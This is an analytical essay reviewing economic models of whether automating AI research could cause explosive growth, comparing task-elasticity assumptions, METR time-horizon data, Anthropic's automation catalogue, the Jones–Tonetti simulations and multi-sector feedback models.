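In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some research tasks, and better technology (a higher A) has two effects. It raises efficiency, the number of researcher-equivalents that a unit of inference compute supplies, in proportion to A^η. It also raises capability, the share of tasks that are automated, α, so the share left to people shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) but never reaches zero. He holds staff and inference compute fixed and treats the tasks as complements.

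AI work, X, grows like A^η, and the ceiling, L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), grows like A^(μ/(1−σ)). Tadepalli proves that effective researchers eventually grow like the slower of the two. Substituting this into the equation for dA/dt gives two conditions, and an explosion requires both:

efficiency returns = λη/(1 − φ) > 1

capability returns = λμ/[(1 − σ)(1 − φ)] > 1

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the tasks left to people limit research progress, as in the model of Aghion and his coauthors. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, there are too few AI workers to cover the additional tasks.

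When η is one, the efficiency condition is φ + λ > 1, which is Whitfill and Wu's condition for substitutes. An explosion is therefore still possible when tasks are complements, but it has an additional requirement about capability, which is easier to meet when σ is higher.

Technology, A, has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or μ directly. But if research input and technology both grew steadily in the past, (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of research input. The unknown parameters then cancel, so efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Capability returns equal the rate at which the human share shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research input.

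Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log units a year (about 2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). Efficiency returns are therefore 1.07, barely enough for an explosion. He estimates that better software alone shrinks the human share by 1.16 log units a year. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45.

At σ = 0, capability returns would still be about 1.35, because only 1 − σ changes, rising from 0.39 to 1. The efficiency returns do not depend on σ. With Tadepalli's central inputs, both conditions therefore hold for every σ between zero and one.

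With these inputs, σ eventually stops affecting even the number of effective researchers. The human share of tasks shrinks faster than AI work grows, so the automated share at some point passes X/(L + X). After that, the number of effective researchers is L + X for any σ. This could take a long time. A laboratory that starts with half its tasks automated and ten times as much AI work as human work would need about eight doublings of cumulative research to reach that point, and σ would affect its progress until then.

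To account for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli draws 200,000 combinations of them at random.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning σ would remove only 2 percent. Published estimates of that rate run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. An explosion occurs in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of the rate's distribution and in 85 percent of those from the fastest fifth.

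The 2 percent figure averages over all the values of σ that he considers, so it is easy to misread. Recalculating the simulation with σ fixed at zero gives an explosion in about 34 percent of draws, compared with 56 percent when σ is fixed at 0.83, the top of his range. Most of the increase occurs below σ = 0.5, so ruling out very low elasticities would be useful, but choosing between 0.6 and 0.8 would have almost no effect on the result.

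### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli considers only values of σ below one. If σ were above one, the capability condition would hold automatically, and an explosion would depend on efficiency alone. His model also cannot describe research that AI has fully automated, and it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgment. If AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as more efficient work on that task.

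The most important omission is research compute. Suppose we use his effective researchers as the cognitive labor in Whitfill and Wu's equation. If research compute and cognitive labor are complements, fixed research compute limits progress, and an explosion again requires φ above one, even when both of his conditions are met.

The result changes even if the elasticity between compute and cognitive labor is exactly one, because the smaller of the two returns must then exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on compute. Efficiency returns of 1.07 would be high enough only if γ were below about 6.5 percent, but Tadepalli cites a figure of about two thirds for compute's share of research spending. Counting experiment compute as a research input also raises past input growth from 0.86 to 1.15 a year, which lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80. An estimate of σ between research compute and researchers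 could therefore change his conclusion far more than a better estimate of the task elasticity.

### Measuring the automated share

How little the task elasticity matters also depends on how fast the human share is actually shrinking. Tadepalli has no complete list of research tasks, so he infers this rate from task lengths. He ranks tasks by the time a skilled person needs and assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a cutoff length and none above it. He sets the cutoff at METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. The automated share is then the fraction of working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

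He uses 96 of METR's test tasks with known human completion times. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74 percent of the total hours, and tasks longer than eight hours for 37 percent. If these tasks represented research, a system with a four-hour horizon could do 26 percent of the work and one with an eight-hour horizon 63 percent.

To extend the calculation to longer tasks, he assumes that the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), a Pareto distribution. His estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to software rather than compute. Multiplying k, the software share and the growth rate of the horizon gives the annual rate of 1.16.

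Only 15 of the 96 tasks take more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours, while many research projects take months. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling automates only 30 percent of the remaining work. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which most research lacks. Length is an imperfect measure of difficulty too, because deciding which experiment to run may take a person an hour and still be beyond an AI system that can write code for days.

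Anthropic's catalogue of research tasks measures automation more directly. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic rated how far AI had automated each of its 378 categories. According to Anthropic's published total, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The share that Claude did not lead therefore shrank at a rate of about 45 percent a year. The task-length method, including the effect of growing compute, implies a rate of 92 percent a year.

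The table shows the capability returns for three ways of estimating how fast the human share shrinks. The other inputs are Tadepalli's. The last column assumes that software also accounts for 46 percent of the change at Anthropic.

| σ | Task lengths, k = 1.31 | Task lengths, k = 0.52 | Anthropic's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 0.61 | 3.45 | 1.4 | 0.81 |
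| 0.83 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

In the first column, σ does not affect whether the capability condition holds. The condition requires σ above 0.46 in the second column and above 0.68 in the third. Both thresholds are within the range of elasticities that forecasters use, so the task elasticity could determine the outcome.

The catalogue figure probably understates what AI can do, because a company may let people lead work that AI could already handle. It also covers only six months, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Anthropic published the ratings for each category every few months, outsiders could see whether the remaining work is shrinking steadily or consists of a few tasks on which AI makes no progress. In the second case, the Pareto assumption would fail and the ceiling would stop rising.

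### Simulating the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti model the same forces across the whole economy, with a task elasticity of 0.3. New ideas make people more productive, and machines much more so. As machines improve, they take over more tasks. Research uses a fixed share of the economy's output, so automating the production of goods also automates research. Ideas get harder to find, with φ = −2 and λ = 1.

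Their two simulations differ in how much faster machines improve than people. In "A.I. as a continuation of historical patterns", machines' productivity at a given task grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has in American private business since 1950. In "A.I. as a break with the past", the gap is 9.5 points throughout the economy, as it has been in the computer industry.

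| | Historical patterns | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth at first | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not in the baseline | just before 2060 |

These figures come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, which warns that the numbers may change. Tadepalli cites a version 0.5. Based on historical patterns, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be without acceleration. The results for the first 75 years are practically the same whether machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or people's share shrinks towards zero. In the computer-industry simulation, incomes stay finite if some essential tasks always require people.

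Low substitution keeps the early gains small. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now earn a third of national income, and nothing else changed, output would rise by 18 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. Faster growth requires automating more tasks, which takes decades in the model.

To find out whether growth explodes in the case where the human share shrinks towards zero, Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of feedback strength, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. They also give an approximation based on observable quantities:

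Φ ≈ [g_L + x/(1 − σ)]/g_Y

People's productivity at their tasks grows at g_L, set at 0.5 percent a year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks at x, initially 1.7 percent a year based on historical patterns and 4 percent in the computer-industry simulation. Total output grows at g_Y, or 3 percent a year. The table applies the formula to other values of σ and keeps everything else the same.

| σ | Φ, historical patterns | Φ, computer industry |
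|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

At the chosen σ, the exact value for historical patterns is 0.95, so growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year instead of exploding. Raising σ to 0.5 makes growth explosive, but the formula for the time to infinity still gives about 170 years at an initial growth rate of 2 percent. So σ determines whether growth eventually explodes, but has little effect on a forecast for this century.

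In the computer-industry simulation, growth explodes at any σ, and the elasticity affects only the timing. The simple formula gives 23 years until the explosion at σ = 0.3 and 13 years at σ = 0.5. Those figures are rough, since the full simulation takes about 40 years at σ = 0.3.

### Objections to the simulations

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. He was responding to an earlier version, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040. His main criticisms are that the model has a single stock of ideas and that its parameters come from decades when AI could not do research.

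With a single stock of ideas, an invention helps with all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey expects firms to direct research at the tasks holding them back, since those are the most valuable to improve. This would make the last human tasks disappear faster than historical patterns suggest. The objection is strong for tasks that are merely expensive to automate, but weaker for tasks that people must do by law or because customers want a person.

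The model's single stock of ideas also prevents AI research from speeding up ahead of the rest of the economy. A better algorithm leads to more research only by raising total output and therefore research spending, whereas a real AI laboratory can use the algorithm the next day. The version of 29 March, which appeared 18 days after Coey's criticism, still has a single stock.

Coey also suggests that AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and raise λ by helping them explore ideas more efficiently. He suggests that people and AI may work together on tasks that machines cannot do alone, whereas in the model either a person or a machine does each task. If AI raised people's productivity at those tasks by 2 percent a year instead of 0.5 percent, Φ based on historical patterns would rise from about 1 to nearly 1.5. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 percent largely by introspection,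 so it deserves as much scrutiny as σ.

Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" as a separate input that grows through investment. This would change little by itself, because machines in the model already replace people at particular tasks and accumulate through investment. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that the model reserves for people or improved faster than the model's machines. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

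### Feedback between different kinds of research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with several research sectors. Better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and better chips speed up research on software. Higher output also funds more research in every sector.

Growth can explode in a network of sectors that speed up each other's research, even if no single sector could do so alone. Suppose that improving software by 1 percent speeds up software research by 0.6 percent and hardware research by 0.5 percent, and that improving hardware by 1 percent speeds up hardware research by 0.6 percent and software research by 0.5 percent. Each sector's feedback on itself is below the threshold of one, but improving both by 1 percent speeds up research in each by 1.1 percent, so growth rates keep rising.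 The general test is whether the matrix of these elasticities has a dominant eigenvalue above one.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Jones and Tonetti's fastest case takes about 40 years. Part of the difference must come from assuming full automation, which removes every human bottleneck from software research at once and makes the task elasticity there irrelevant.

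Davidson and colleagues also report that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition, in which a sufficiently rapid fall in the human share makes up for a low σ. The forecaster therefore again needs evidence on how fast the remaining human tasks are being automated.

### The strength of the feedback today

A forecaster can also measure the feedback directly, without first choosing a production function. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities: how much algorithms improve when research input rises, how much research input rises when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve. If the product is above one, AI progress can accelerate without growth in compute or staff.

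Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their rough calibration, the feedback loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that productivity has risen about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched. Today's feedback would therefore be about 60 percent as strong as it must be to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

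This method doesn't need an estimate of σ to describe the present, but extrapolating the result does. In a CES function, the elasticity of research input with respect to AI work equals AI's share of research cost. If that share is half today and AI work grows tenfold with the same tasks automated, the share falls to 9 percent at σ = 0.5 and rises to 76 percent at σ = 2. The measured feedback could therefore shrink to less than a fifth of its present strength or grow by half.

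Different parts of AI development can also hold each other back. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a system needs two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If both use the same amount of compute at first, reducing one's compute use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress accelerates in a temporary "growth spurt", then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. The gains might also remain limited to tasks with easily checked results, such as optimizing code, and have little effect on the wider economy.

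In a note for METR, two of the authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9 percent figure is especially uncertain because it relies on gains reported by engineers, and developers in METR's early-2025 trial badly misjudged their own gains. If the true gain per point were 5 percent, the feedback would be only a third as strong as it needs to be.
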